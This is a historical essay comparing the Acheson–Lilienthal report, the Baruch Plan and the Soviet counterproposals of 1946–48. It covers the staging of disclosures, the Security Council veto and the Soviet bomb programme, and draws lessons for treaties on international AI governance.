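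Acheson's committee said openly that the United States would not have to stop making atomic bombs when it proposed the plan or when the ADA started work. It would have to stop at some stage, on a date the American government would choose in light of world events. The committee was careful not to rule out stopping at the outset.

Under the Acheson–Lilienthal report, an American negotiator could have offered an early halt to bomb production as a sign of good faith, but Baruch's terms left little room for that offer. He said that manufacture would stop after countries had agreed on an adequate system of control, put it into effective operation and set penalties for breaking the rules. Existing bombs would then be disposed of under the treaty, and the Atomic Development Authority would have full information on how to produce atomic energy.

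In his speech, Baruch said the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the control system was working. He promised to yield control of atomic activities in stages, but he proposed no partial cuts to the arsenal along the way. Atomic Archive's history of the Manhattan Project describes the plan instead as one in which the United States would cut its arsenal step by step, as each stage of control took effect.

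The order of the steps matters most if the agreement breaks down. The table below shows where each side would have stood after a collapse at any of four points. It follows the sequence in Acheson's letter and Baruch's condition for giving up the bombs. Each row includes the losses from the rows above it. The later rows are less certain because countries still had to negotiate most of the schedule.

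| The deal collapses | The United States has revealed or surrendered | The Soviet Union has revealed or surrendered | The United States still has |
|---|---|---|---|
| During the talks, before a treaty | Theoretical information that might save a rival up to a year | Nothing that either document required | All its bombs and plants, and most of its secrets |
| After the ADA takes control of raw materials | Most of its scientific knowledge, what it knows about uranium, and control of its ore | What it knows about uranium, the location and size of its deposits, and control of its ore | Its bombs and working plants, possibly still making more |
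| After the ADA takes over production | Industrial know-how and legal control of Oak Ridge and Hanford | Any production plants of its own, though it may have gained an ADA plant on its soil | Existing bombs, and plants on its territory that it could seize |
| After the ADA takes over explosives and the bombs are gone | The design of the bomb, the Los Alamos laboratory and its arsenal | Any lawful weapons programme | Experienced staff and ADA plants on its territory, with similar plants elsewhere |

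The second row is the worst for the Soviet Union, which would have shown where its uranium was and how much it had to a rival that still had a working bomb industry. The United States could not have taken back its scientific secrets either, but even with the theory, Moscow would have been years away from a weapon. By the last row the positions are much closer, and American officials would have had more reason to worry.

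Zaidi and Dafoe call this imbalance a "hidden U.S. veto", because the United States could walk away after the early stages having lost little. The description is fair, but they attribute the problem to Baruch. They say he insisted on a survey of Soviet resources as a first step while the United States revealed nothing in return. The board had already made raw materials the ADA's first job. The survey would have covered every country, and the United States would have made two disclosures of its own by then. The board also said openly that if the plan broke down during the transition, the United States would be in a favourable position with regard to atomic weapons.

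The idea of proceeding in stages predated Baruch's appointment. Wu attributes the insistence on a step-by-step approach to Acheson's committee, and the UN General Assembly had asked in January for separate stages. Baruch can fairly be blamed for tying the end of bomb production to a vague test, but not for the order of the stages.

### Wallace's two cards

Henry Wallace (1946), still secretary of commerce, urged Truman in a letter dated 23 July to build "mutual trust and confidence" with Moscow. He objected that the American plan asked the Soviet Union to show its only two cards first. Those cards were Washington's ignorance of how much uranium and thorium the Soviet Union had and of how far its atomic research had progressed. The United States, with its bombs and bomb factories, could then decide whether to continue the game.

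The Department of Commerce published the letter on 18 September, when it seemed likely to leak. According to Papers Past's *Wallace Again*, a news report from that month, Wallace wanted a treaty even if critics called it appeasement. He accepted that the Soviet Union might prefer to stall until it had caught up in atomic weapons, but thought the United States should seek an agreement anyway.

Baruch met Wallace to go over the facts, but Wallace would not concede any errors. According to the notes to Baruch's *Telephone Message from Bernard Baruch for Eleanor Roosevelt*, Baruch then called Wallace's account of the plan either "misinformation or complete distortion" at a press conference on 2 October, and Wallace replied that Baruch's "stern and inflexible" attitude had created the impasse at the UN.

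Baruch's speech contains a better defence than his remark to the press. In it, he said that the charter should fix the stages or the means of moving between them, so the United States would not have been free to add conditions after signing. The United States would also have made its first disclosures during the talks, before the Soviet Union had to show anything.

These points answer only part of the objection. The United States would have given up little with its first disclosure, while the Soviet Union would have given up half of an already weak bargaining position. Baruch also never said who would decide whether the control system was "adequate". The consultants had at least suggested that the ADA might certify its own control of raw materials before it moved on to other work, so the United States would not have made that decision. Wallace was right about the order of events, and his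 complaint applies to the Acheson–Lilienthal report as much as to the Baruch Plan. But this doesn't settle whether a different order would have won Soviet agreement.

### What changes in the arguments about AI

Hatz writes that Bohr's appeals, the Acheson–Lilienthal report and the Baruch Plan each proposed handing atomic technology to an international organisation with a monopoly on all dangerous work. That is true of the report and roughly true of the Baruch Plan, but not of Bohr's appeals. Zaidi and Dafoe, whom she cites for the passage, explain that Bohr wanted a complete exchange of information, cooperation among scientists and some guarantee of common security. He gave no details about verification, raw materials or what to do with existing bombs and plants.

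Hatz's broader point, that the bomb made people take radical ideas seriously, still holds after the correction, but the history of the proposal for international ownership is about two years shorter. The people who proposed it had first tried to design an inspection system and changed their minds after several weeks of studying mines, reactors and separation plants. Anyone who cites them as a precedent for an international AI authority should probably expect to do similar technical work before choosing an institution.

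Some retellings reduce the American side of the bargain to a promise to disarm one day. This is close to the truth for the bombs themselves, since neither document set a date and Baruch's condition was hard to test. The objection that the missing date made the Baruch Plan unfair applies equally to the Acheson–Lilienthal report. But these retellings leave out the scientific and industrial information the United States would have shared, the transfer of its plants to the ADA and the construction of similar plants abroad. Some of these concessions would have come well before disarmament.

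Boudreaux and colleagues take the Soviet rejection as a warning against terms that lock in one country's lead. That warning applies to both the Acheson–Lilienthal report and the Baruch Plan. An AI proposal based on the earlier report would avoid Baruch's penalties and his demand about the veto, but it would still have to deal with a transition in which the leading country kept its advantage while its rivals opened up.

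Separating the two documents is most useful for understanding the argument of Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*. One of their options for AI is an "International Monopoly", in which a single organisation controls the most advanced technology. Because they draw on the Acheson–Lilienthal report, they can argue for this option without defending Baruch's terms on punishment or the veto. Much like the report's consultants, they find a monopoly attractive because it would need less intrusive monitoring than a system of checks on national programmes.

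However, the consultants' case for lighter monitoring depended heavily on uranium, which was the only natural material that could sustain a chain reaction, was rarely found in rich deposits, and had few commercial uses. They thought the problem would be vastly harder if atomic energy could come from something as common as clay or iron. Emery-Xu and colleagues find bottlenecks in the AI supply chain too, but they also point out that software and data are easy to copy and that ordinary people already have access to AI. An international body might be able to control the most advanced chips in the way the ADA would have controlled ore, but it would have a much harder time controlling algorithms.

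Even with uranium, control would have been "less intrusive" only in relative terms. ADA staff would have run mines and plants inside member countries, and its geologists would have kept the right to resurvey any region.

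## The Security Council veto: what Baruch asked for and how the plan was blocked

Accounts of the Baruch Plan use "the veto" for two different powers of the Security Council's permanent members. The first is the power to block punishment of a country that broke the atomic treaty. Baruch wanted to remove this power, but it could have mattered only once a treaty existed. The second is the power to stop the Council from approving the plan at all. The Soviet Union used this power in June 1948, and Baruch's demand would not have taken it away.

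### What Baruch asked for

In his speech of 14 June 1946, which Atomic Archive reproduces, Baruch pointed out that the UN Charter allowed punishment only if all five permanent members agreed. He said he was concerned with the veto "only as it affects this particular problem", and he wanted no veto "to protect those who violate their solemn agreements" on atomic energy. The five members would have kept their veto over all other Council business.

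Baruch's clause was so narrow that it would have affected none of the seven Soviet vetoes listed in the United Nations' *Meetings conducted by the Security Council in 1948*. Three concerned applications to join the UN, two concerned Czechoslovakia, one concerned Berlin and one concerned the reports of the UN Atomic Energy Commission (UNAEC). Even the vote on the UNAEC reports was about approving the plan, not punishing a violator. Zaidi and Dafoe therefore overstate the clause's reach when they write that Baruch's plan abolished the Council's veto "in relation to atomic matters".

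A separate question was whether a government could block the new authority's daily work, such as an inspection. The Spectator (1946), a British weekly, supported Baruch, arguing that the authority needed freedom of action, though the words it quoted from him were about punishment. The UNAEC's first report, in December 1946, ruled out a veto over both punishment and daily work.

By then the Soviet Union had agreed that the veto would not apply to most of the daily work of control and inspection. Kihss (1946), in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0* for the New York Herald Tribune, reported that Foreign Minister Molotov had accepted this during the autumn session of the General Assembly. Gromyko confirmed on 30 December that control and inspection bodies should follow their own rules and decide by majority "in appropriate cases".

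Moscow still wanted those bodies to sit within the Security Council's system. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, a commentary on documents from Stalin's papers, describes a cable of 7 November in which Molotov proposed this, and Stalin approved it two days later. In December, Gromyko complained that the American text placed control within the framework of the UN rather than that of the Council. The difference could have mattered a good deal, because a permanent member might have used its veto to interfere with an agency that answered to the Council. The UNAEC never worked out exactly how the agency would relate to the Council.

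### Three possible violators

The effect of Baruch's clause would have depended on who broke the treaty. In the 1940s the Council needed seven of eleven votes for a substantive decision, including those of all five permanent members. Baruch did not say in his speech what voting rule would replace this one for atomic violations. The table below assumes that any seven votes would have been enough, and that the violator has seized a plant owned by the Atomic Development Authority (ADA).

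| Violator | If the veto applies | If no veto applies | What the clause changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small state with no powerful friend | The Council acts unless a permanent member objects | The Council acts on any seven votes | Little, except that no permanent member can hold up action |
| An ally of a permanent member | The ally's protector can block action | Seven votes can order sanctions, and the protector must accept or defy them | A great deal |
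| A permanent member | The violator blocks action against itself | Seven votes can order sanctions, but someone must enforce them on a great power | Mainly the legal position |

All five permanent members would have had reason to stop a small state from getting the bomb, so the Council could probably have acted under the ordinary veto rule. But one of them might still have delayed to get something in return, and Baruch feared there would be little time for that once a state had seized a plant.

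Now suppose that Poland had seized the plant. Under the ordinary rule, the Soviet Union could have stopped the Council from acting. Other countries could still have responded on their own, as the Acheson–Lilienthal report expected them to, but without the Council's authority. Under Baruch's rule, the Council could have ordered a trade embargo on Poland, and the Soviet Union would have had to choose between tolerating the embargo and openly breaking it. An embargo might have worked against a country of Poland's size. Baruch's rule would have applied equally to an ally of the United States, if seven members were willing to vote against that ally.

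If the Soviet Union or the United States had seized an atomic plant, a seven-vote majority in the Security Council would have decided very little. The Council had no army, and an embargo on a great power would have worked slowly at best, so whatever the vote, other countries would have had to decide whether to fight.

### Was the clause irrelevant?

Several of Baruch's American critics thought this last case made the whole demand pointless. Wallace, in the letter to Truman that Papers Past reported, called the veto question "irrelevant" and said nobody should have raised it. Acheson and the newspaper columnist Walter Lippmann also thought the clause was useless. If a great power broke the treaty, the others would have to go to war or back down, whatever the voting rule. Zaidi and Dafoe also think the veto was "probably strategically worthless" as an issue, because the only real sanction was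 the threat of war.

*Atomic Power*, a newspaper dialogue from January 1947 (Papers Past), extends this argument, arguing that if countries had already acted against the violator before the Council met, the violator's delegate would be unlikely to be present to cast a veto. His absence would still deprive the Council of the unanimity it technically needed, so majority voting would help only by giving full formal approval to action already under way.

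Even that benefit may have been smaller than the dialogue suggests. The Security Council adopted three resolutions on the Korean War between 25 June and 7 July 1950, while the Soviet delegate was boycotting it. The resolutions appear in a United Nations report on the Council's work. The members who voted for them did not treat the Soviet absence as a veto. A Council that took the same view could have approved action against an absent violator without Baruch's clause.

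The UNAEC's first report offered another way round the veto. According to Kihss, it said that a grave violation might give rise to the right of self-defence, which countries can use without waiting for a vote. The Charter mentions self-defence against an armed attack, so applying it to a country that had seized a plant but attacked nobody would have required a broad reading. But if governments had accepted that reading, they would not have needed the Council's approval to act in an emergency.

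These points support the critics when the violator is a great power, but much less when it is a great power's ally, because the Council could then have used pressure short of war and one veto could have prevented it. The critics' argument also allows for few options between war and doing nothing. Baruch presumed that no country would start a war with only one bomb, so other governments might have had months to cut off trade or take over the ADA plants on their own soil. A Council decision could have made it easier for hesitant governments to join in, though it is hard to say how much.

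Baruch defended the clause mainly on grounds of speed and public trust. "The bomb does not wait upon debate," he told the UNAEC in June, and he thought people wanted "an international law with teeth in it". He did not explain in that speech how a vote would help against a great power that was prepared to fight. Late in December, according to a second-hand report by Kihss, he added that only would-be violators wanted a veto. Gromyko called such statements "light-minded".

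Baruch's remark has some logic. A country that means to keep its promises, and does not want to protect those who break theirs, seems to lose nothing by giving up the power to block punishment, provided it trusts those who will judge it. An innocent country that expected the other members to convict it on weak evidence would have a good reason to want a veto.

American officials disagreed about the veto, as the Department of Energy notes. Admiral William Leahy, the president's military chief of staff, suggested that Baruch seek an agreement outlawing the use of atomic bombs in war "except when authorized" by a majority vote. Baruch did not put this in his speech, but it shows why Moscow might have regarded majority voting as more than a technicality. While only the United States had atomic bombs, any such authorisation would in practice have permitted an American attack.

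### The American majority

The Soviet Union expected to lose most votes. Nuremberg Media's *Andrei Gromyko Flatly Rejects Baruch Plan at United Nations* (2021), a short popular account, says the Soviets objected because decisions would be made by majority, and "the majority clearly belonged to the United States". *The Failure of the U.N. Atomic Energy Commission*, a scholarly study from the period, describes the veto as a "great comfort and reassurance" to the Soviets against a usually hostile Council majority.

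The votes on atomic energy support this. In the UNAEC in December 1946, nine of the eleven Security Council members voted for the American position, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. In June 1948 the Council voted nine to two on the same subject. By then all six elected members had been replaced, and the only member that voted with the Soviet Union was Ukraine, a Soviet republic with its own seat at the UN.

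Baruch's clause treated all countries alike, but the Soviet Union had much more reason to fear it than the United States did. With nine votes, the United States could have lost two supporters and still had the seven it needed to punish a Soviet ally. The Soviet Union and its partner would have needed five more votes to punish an American ally.

These figures do not show that the Council would have punished an innocent country. A government could support international control without being willing to impose sanctions whenever Washington asked. Before the December vote, several delegations looked for wording that would achieve Baruch's aim without the word "veto", hoping to keep the Soviet Union from rejecting the plan. Still, Soviet leaders would have had to rely on governments that had so far mostly voted with the Americans to act independently.

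In public, Gromyko made a legal argument. He told the UNAEC that the Council's work for peace depended on unanimity among the five great powers, and that Baruch's proposal undermined this unanimity and contradicted the Charter. He asked the delegates to remove the clause and said he objected to its substance as well as its wording.

### Ten votes to none

The plan came before three UN bodies between 1946 and 1948. A permanent member had a veto in only one of them.

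| Date | Body | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 December 1946 | UNAEC | Adopt the first report, including the ban on a veto over punishment | 10 for, none against, 2 abstentions |
| March 1947 | Security Council | What to do with the first report | The Council asks for a second report |
| September 1947 | UNAEC | Adopt the second report | Approved, with the Soviet Union against |
| May 1948 | UNAEC | Adopt the third report and recommend suspending the talks | Approved by a majority |
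| 22 June 1948 | Security Council | Approve all three reports | 9 for, 2 against; vetoed by the Soviet Union |
| 22 June 1948 | Security Council | Send the reports to the General Assembly | 9 for, none against, 2 abstentions |
| 4 November 1948 | General Assembly | Approve the majority's plan and decide what the UNAEC should do next | Approved; the UNAEC is to continue |

Baruch began pressing for a decision on 5 December 1946, when he put his recommendations to the UNAEC. Its working committee approved everything except the part about the veto, which it left to the full commission. On 30 December Gromyko asked the delegates to go through the American recommendations item by item and correct them. The Dutch delegate suggested a separate vote on the veto clauses, to show how much else the members agreed on, but did not press it.

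At 3:27 that afternoon the UNAEC voted on the whole report. Kihss lists the ten countries in favour as the United States, Britain, France, China, Australia, Brazil, Canada, Egypt, Mexico and the Netherlands. Poland's delegate, Oscar Lange, said he was abstaining because parts of the report lacked the agreement of the five great powers, though he praised the work that had gone into it. The Department of Energy dates the vote to 31 December, but that was the deadline for sending the report to the Council.

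Kihss was too hopeful in calling the veto over punishment the only major point of disagreement, because Gromyko had also asked again for an early treaty banning the bomb, while the majority wanted the ban to be one part of a larger treaty on control. The Department of Energy says the Soviet Union was unwilling to surrender its veto and abstained on the grounds that the plan did not prohibit the bomb. Both objections were on the record that day, and neither source shows which mattered more to Moscow.

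When Truman accepted Baruch's resignation a few days later, he wrote that ten countries to none had "accepted" the American proposal. The ten countries had voted for a report to the Security Council, and none of them had agreed to hand over a mine or a reactor. In March 1947 the Council asked for another report without deciding whether to approve the plan.

### The Soviet veto of June 1948

In its third report, which went to the Security Council on 26 May 1948, the UNAEC recommended suspending its negotiations until the General Assembly found that the situation had changed, or until the UNAEC's permanent members found a basis for agreement.

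The American government expected a Soviet veto and planned around it. In a telegram prepared in June, the US State Department (1948) told its delegation to finish the Council debate before July, because Ukraine would chair the Council that month and the Soviet Union would do so in August. The delegation was to draw the world's attention to the soundness of the majority's proposals and the Soviet refusal to accept them, in preparation for a debate in the General Assembly. If the Soviet Union used its veto, a friendly member was to propose simply sending the reports to the Assembly. In the "unlikely event" of a Soviet vote in favour, the Council was to adjourn while the delegation waited for new instructions.

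The UN Security Council's *Three Hundred and Twenty-Fifth Meeting* (1948) records that on 22 June Dmitry Manuilsky, the Ukrainian delegate, attacked both the proposal to suspend the UNAEC and the American insistence on control before a ban. He asked the members to imagine that Chicago had decided to stop slaughtering cattle. He said the obvious course would be to forbid slaughter and then enforce the ban, but under the American approach the butchers could first demand control over metal ore and the workshops that made their knives.

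The joke leaves out the problem that had led the American consultants to propose international ownership. An inspector can see whether a slaughterhouse is killing cattle, but can't see what a reactor's owner intends to do with its plutonium.

The Council then voted on the American draft resolution, with nine members in favour and the Soviet Union and Ukraine against. The chairman, Faris El-Khouri of Syria, had ruled that the question was one of substance, so the Soviet vote was enough to defeat the resolution. General Andrew McNaughton of Canada immediately called the Soviet vote a veto, and the UN's list of the year's meetings describes it the same way.

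McNaughton next proposed sending all three reports to the General Assembly, much as the State Department had planned. Council members then argued about whether the new resolution was procedural. No permanent member could veto a procedural decision, but under the great powers' 1945 San Francisco declaration, they could veto the decision about whether a resolution was procedural. A permanent member could therefore cast a "double veto", first to have a resolution treated as substantive and then to defeat it. The Soviet Union had done this over Czechoslovakia a month earlier.

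Gromyko insisted that the Canadian resolution was substantive, but he did not force a vote on the point. He and Manuilsky abstained, and the resolution passed by nine votes to none. "I kept my word and did not vote against the resolution," Gromyko told the Council afterwards.

The Soviet veto had the odd immediate effect of keeping the negotiations formally alive. The American resolution would have approved the majority's plan and the recommendation to suspend the UNAEC, but it would not have created the ADA, which needed a treaty. El-Khouri concluded that, since the resolution had failed, the Council had not accepted the suspension and the UNAEC still had to do its job.

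### The Assembly's approval and the UNAEC's end

The Soviet Union had no veto in the General Assembly, which on 4 November 1948 approved the main findings and proposals in the UNAEC's first two reports as the basis for a control system. This was the broadest endorsement the plan based on Baruch's proposals received. The vote did not bring control any closer, because the Assembly could recommend a treaty but could not make the Soviet Union sign one.

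The Assembly declined to let the UNAEC stop. According to a French delegate's summary in the United Nations record of a 1949 Council meeting, the Assembly accepted the idea of consultations among the permanent members but also told the UNAEC to review its programme of work. The UNAEC met again, and by the end of July 1949 it had concluded that more discussion would serve no purpose until those members found some common ground. The French delegate supported a Canadian resolution on the matter, saying it would let the Council fulfil the only responsibility it then had.

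The Assembly suspended the UNAEC's work in November 1949, and the commission was mostly inactive after that. In January 1952 the Assembly dissolved it and created a Disarmament Commission to deal with atomic and conventional weapons together.

### How the vetoes appear in later accounts

Zaidi and Dafoe place the December 1946 vote in the Security Council, and they also write that people understood the two abstentions as an effective veto. That reading is right about the politics, because the Soviet Union had shown that it would not join and it could block the plan when the Council came to vote. But the abstentions did not defeat anything in the UNAEC, which adopted the report. Abstaining did not amount to a veto in the Council either. In June 1948 Gromyko maintained that the Canadian resolution was substantive, but he still let it pass by abstaining.

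Negotiating AI controls in a body where nobody has a veto can stop one government from holding up a report or a recommendation, but it cannot make that government agree to a treaty. The Americans had two such bodies and won in both. They still had no treaty, because the country whose atomic work they most wanted to control would not agree to one. Someone designing an AI treaty could easily miss this if they relied on Zaidi and Dafoe's version, in which a widely supported plan fell at the last vote because of the Council's rules. That version suggests that avoiding the veto would be enough.

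Popular accounts often say that the Soviet Union vetoed the Baruch Plan. This is defensible if it refers to the resolution of June 1948, but not if it places the veto in 1946. Nuremberg Media's *Baruch Plan on Nuclear Arms Control Presented to UN* (2021), for example, says the Security Council failed to approve the plan in December 1946. The Wilson Center gives the correct vote in the UNAEC, but then says the plan was not adopted because the Soviet Union had a veto in the Council. The Soviet Union did have that power, but it did not use it on the plan until eighteen months after the UNAEC vote.

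Those months matter for dating the failure of the talks. The Department of Energy considers the plan a dead letter by early 1947, and in 1948 the State Department had no instructions ready in case the Soviet Union accepted. A treaty designer who thinks the plan was alive until the veto might focus on winning one decisive vote on AI, when the useful bargaining would have to happen much earlier. UN records clearly show that the Soviet Union did later cast a veto, so it would be the opposite mistake to conclude from its abstention in 1946 that it never did.

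Other writing on AI leaves out the dispute over the veto, including Hatz's list of reasons the plan failed and Maness's sentence in Townhall. This does little damage to Hatz's general point, because her list includes sovereignty, and a government that objects to punishment by majority vote is partly objecting to a loss of sovereignty. But the omission matters to a treaty designer, who may otherwise think that the 1946 quarrel was only about who should disarm first, and that the choice of who judges violations can wait until after the main agreement.

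By December 1946 the two sides were closer on how inspectors should make their daily decisions than on who could order punishment. A treaty on AI could run into the same problem. If it banned certain training runs, an ally of the United States or China might still allow one in a data centre on its territory. Letting the ally's protector veto any penalty would leave a large gap in the treaty. Removing the veto might close the gap, but only if both powers trusted the countries that would be voting. And if the United States or China carried out the banned run itself, the others would still need a way to apply pressure that did not depend on winning a vote.

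## The Soviet bomb programme during the negotiations

The Soviet Union was already building a bomb when Baruch presented the American offer and when Gromyko made his counterproposal to ban atomic weapons. Short accounts of the Baruch Plan often imply that the Soviet programme began only after Moscow had considered and rejected the offer. Stalin had restarted nuclear research in 1942 and turned it into a crash programme in August 1945, ten months before Baruch's speech. The first Soviet reactor started up in the week before the UN Atomic Energy Commission (UNAEC) voted on Baruch's terms.

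### Work that began before the offer

Soviet spies obtained a copy of the Maud report, in which a committee of scientists told the British government that an atomic bomb was feasible. The source was almost certainly John Cairncross, a member of the Cambridge spy ring, according to a New York Review of Books review of David Holloway's history *Stalin and the Bomb*. Moscow also had intelligence about a German project. In 1942, with the German army advancing into the Soviet Union, Stalin consulted several scientists without telling them what the spies had found, and decided to go ahead with a bomb project.

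The physicist Igor Kurchatov became the Soviet bomb project's scientific director in 1943. According to the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), he could not tell his colleagues about the espionage, so he suggested promising lines of research at meetings and seminars, and they then did their own work on them. One of his deputies later wrote a biography that emphasised his scientific intuition. Holloway notes in the Wilson Center's *Cold War International History Project Bulletin* (1994) that Kurchatov's reports on the intelligence, released much later, explain much of that intuition, since he knew in detail what the Americans were doing.

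The Soviet bomb project moved slowly during the war. Stalin, Molotov and Lavrenti Beria, the head of the secret police, knew a lot about the Manhattan Project, but they felt no urgency until the bombing of Hiroshima, even when the first American test was close. Holloway told American Experience's *Soviet Reactions to Hiroshima* that Stalin and the leadership saw the bombing as directed against the Soviet Union. By the end of August 1945, Stalin had put Beria in charge of a special committee to build a Soviet bomb.

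Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, supplied the information for a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. Kurchatov and Yulii Khariton, who headed weapons design, based the first Soviet bomb on it. Atomic Archive's *The Soviet Atomic Bomb* calls their bomb a near copy of the Nagasaki weapon. Soviet engineers still had to find uranium, build reactors and extract plutonium. But Moscow already had the bomb's design through espionage, which made the American offer to share it less valuable. Under the Acheson–Lilienthal report, the design was the last secret the United States would share.

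| Date | The Soviet programme | The diplomacy |
|---|---|---|
| 1942–1943 | Stalin resumes nuclear research; Kurchatov becomes scientific director | No proposals yet |
| August 1945 | Stalin launches a crash programme | The joint Western call for a UN commission is three months away |
| 1946 | Mines in the Urals are producing uranium; German specialists make uranium metal near Moscow | The UN creates the UNAEC; Baruch and Gromyko present their plans |
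| Christmas 1946 | The first Soviet reactor starts up | The UNAEC adopts its first report on 30 December |
| Summer 1947 | A German plant ships purified calcium for uranium production | Gromyko presents Soviet proposals for inspection |
| April–June 1948 | Work continues | The UNAEC rejects the Soviet proposals and reports an impasse; the Soviet Union casts its veto |
| July 1949 | American analysts see signs of a finished plutonium plant | The UNAEC concludes that more discussion is pointless |
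| 29 August 1949 | First test, in Kazakhstan | The General Assembly suspends the UNAEC's work in November |

Neither side had agreed to stop its weapons work during the negotiations, so the Soviet Union broke no promise by continuing its bomb programme. The United States went on making bombs throughout the talks.

### What Stalin's cables show

In 2020 the Wilson Center published a collection of documents from Stalin's papers with a commentary by Holloway. Most of the documents come from the last three months of 1946, when the UNAEC was discussing atomic energy and a committee of the whole General Assembly was discussing a general reduction of armaments.

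On 27 October Molotov sent Stalin an outline of a speech to the UN General Assembly, in which he called a ban on atomic weapons the most important step in reducing armaments. When he gave the speech two days later, he condemned the Baruch Plan as a device for keeping the American monopoly. He warned that the other side might answer with atomic bombs of its own, "and perhaps something else".

The Soviet position on inspection was changing at about the same time. On 12 October Dmitri Skobeltsyn, a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation, wrote to Molotov and Beria to complain of the delegation's "passive defense" in the UNAEC. He thought its position was weak because it seemed to oppose verification altogether. Just over two weeks later, Stalin told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary, and Holloway presumes that the two events were connected. When Stalin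 approved Molotov's proposal for inspection bodies in November, he asked only that atomic inspection be kept separate from inspection of other arms cuts, because he thought atomic inspection should be permanent and the other temporary.

Stalin also intervened in the drafting. In early December he accepted an American resolution on arms reduction as a basis for discussion, insisted on particular wording, and advised Molotov against proposing additions that he expected to be rejected. The Assembly's committee adopted the resolution unanimously, with most of the wording Molotov wanted.

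The cables are good evidence that Stalin and Molotov directed the talks closely and would change their public position when it was harming them. They are much weaker evidence of what either man would have accepted, because a sincere negotiator and a propagandist could have sent much the same cables. Holloway warns that close attention does not mean they thought an agreement possible or even desirable. Stalin wanted to deny the United States any political benefit from its monopoly, and a coherent alternative to the Baruch Plan served that purpose whether or not he meant it.

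Skobeltsyn's letter also shows that Beria, who was responsible for building the Soviet bomb, was receiving advice on how to negotiate its prohibition. The commentary does not report a reply from him.

Some forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up making his own bomb, and that Stalin understood Truman would not give up American weapons either. Gromyko had conducted the negotiations, so his opinion counts for a lot, but he was judging Stalin's thinking in hindsight. His account also describes two leaders who each expected the other to refuse, which is different from one leader refusing a credible offer.

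### The Gromyko plan

Gromyko presented two papers on 19 June 1946. The first was the draft treaty, under which countries would promise never to make or use atomic weapons and would destroy all existing ones within three months of the treaty coming into force. The treaty would call violations a crime against humanity, and countries would pass laws within six months to punish them severely. A press report of the time, *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, adds that any country could sign, whether or not it belonged to the UN.

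The second paper was Gromyko's *Proposal concerning the organization of the work of the Commission* (1946). According to Zaidi and Dafoe, he wanted two committees under the Security Council, one to organise the exchange of scientific information and the other to see that countries kept the agreement. The Department of Energy notes that governments would consider how to check compliance only after the ban took effect.

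Until they had done so, each government would have policed itself. Gromyko defended this on grounds of sovereignty, saying that nations should punish violators within their own borders. A Soviet court would then have had to try Beria for running a project that Stalin had ordered. According to *Soviet's Proposal*, another 1946 press report, the Dutch delegate Eelco van Kleffens replied by listing earlier bans that had failed, including one on poisoning wells.

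Washington also had a military objection to the Gromyko plan. Bertrand Goldschmidt, who had been scientific adviser to the French delegation at the UNAEC, explains in *A forerunner of the NPT?* (1986) that the United States was cutting its conventional forces and relying on the bomb to contain the Soviet divisions in Europe. He calls the plan tantamount to one-sided American disarmament, with nothing in return and no international check on whether others were obeying the treaty.

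He also thinks the destruction of the American bombs would have been fairly easy to verify, because the United States had only about half a dozen in mid-1946, too few for it to hide a significant number. New production would have been harder to check. A Soviet reactor built after the ban could have made plutonium, and no foreign inspector would have had the right to visit it. The UNAEC majority made this general point in the draft report that Gromyko cabled to Moscow in December. In the Wilson Center's translation, the majority called a ban an essential part of any control system but said it could not by itself protect countries that complied.

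Gromyko reasonably asked the Americans why anyone should go on stockpiling atomic weapons if all agreed to use atomic energy only for peace. Baruch answered that the bombs were security against a breakdown. The Soviet government also saw them as the only atomic weapons anyone could drop on a Soviet city. The Soviet Union protected itself partly by keeping the location of its military and industrial sites secret, and Goldschmidt says it was not ready to give up that secrecy before the American bombs were gone.

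According to Zaidi and Dafoe, historians believe that Moscow put forward its own plan as propaganda, not expecting it to be accepted and perhaps also hoping to learn more about the American programme. That seems likely, but the plan could still have reflected a real interest, since destroying the American arsenal would have served Soviet security very well.

### The Soviet control proposals of 1947

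On 11 June 1947, nearly a year after the Gromyko plan, Gromyko gave the UNAEC a second set of proposals that went much further on inspection, which many accounts of the Soviet position omit. The proposals would have created an International Control Commission within the framework of the Security Council, with the same member states as the UNAEC and its own international staff.

The new body's inspectors would have had access to any facility that mined, produced or stored atomic materials. They could have weighed and analysed the materials, checked accounts and demanded explanations from governments. The body could also have done peaceful research to keep its staff up to date with the science, much as the Atomic Development Authority (ADA) would have done.

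The British delegate sent Gromyko written questions. Gromyko answered that inspectors would visit periodically, at varying intervals, and could carry out special investigations when they suspected a breach of the ban. He ruled out continuous inspection because it would "become supervision and management". A week before presenting the proposals, he had called the majority's ideas on international ownership and management "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable".

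| Subject | Baruch Plan, June 1946 | Gromyko plan, June 1946 | Soviet proposals, June 1947 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous plants | The ADA manages or owns them | Countries keep them | Countries keep them |
| Inspection | The ADA has free access, as well as running the plants | Left for later | Periodic visits, with special investigations on suspicion |
| Punishment | Penalties set by treaty, with no veto | National laws and courts | Inspectors make recommendations to the Security Council |
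| American bombs | Disposed of once controls work | Destroyed within three months | Banned before the treaty on inspection is concluded |

The last row shows why Washington still refused. The Soviet Union insisted that the ban take effect before governments concluded the separate treaty on inspection. The United States would have had to destroy its bombs before negotiating over who could visit Soviet plants. If those talks had failed, it would have had no bombs and there would have been no inspectors in Soviet plants, while the Soviet reactor was already running.

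The UNAEC held only a few meetings on the Soviet proposals, which Time magazine described as "cut from old cloth". The Soviet Union still opposed the majority's plan. At the end of August Gromyko called its detailed proposals for a control agency a threat to national sovereignty, as the Greymouth Evening Star's *Russia Rejects Atomic Energy Control Plan* (1947) reported. On 5 April 1948 the UNAEC voted nine to two against the Soviet proposals. Experts from Canada, China, France and Britain had prepared a joint statement saying that the Soviet proposals would not stop countries from diverting material, could not detect secret plants and did not provide for prompt enforcement.

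Goldschmidt helped to write that statement and later had doubts about it. He had told colleagues in Paris, the day after Gromyko presented the proposals, that the chance of agreement had risen from one in ten thousand to perhaps one in fifty. Looking back, he thought he and the other Western experts had been too attached to international ownership to see the merits of inspection. He pointed out that the Soviet scheme resembled the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of twenty years later and was stricter in that it covered uranium mines.

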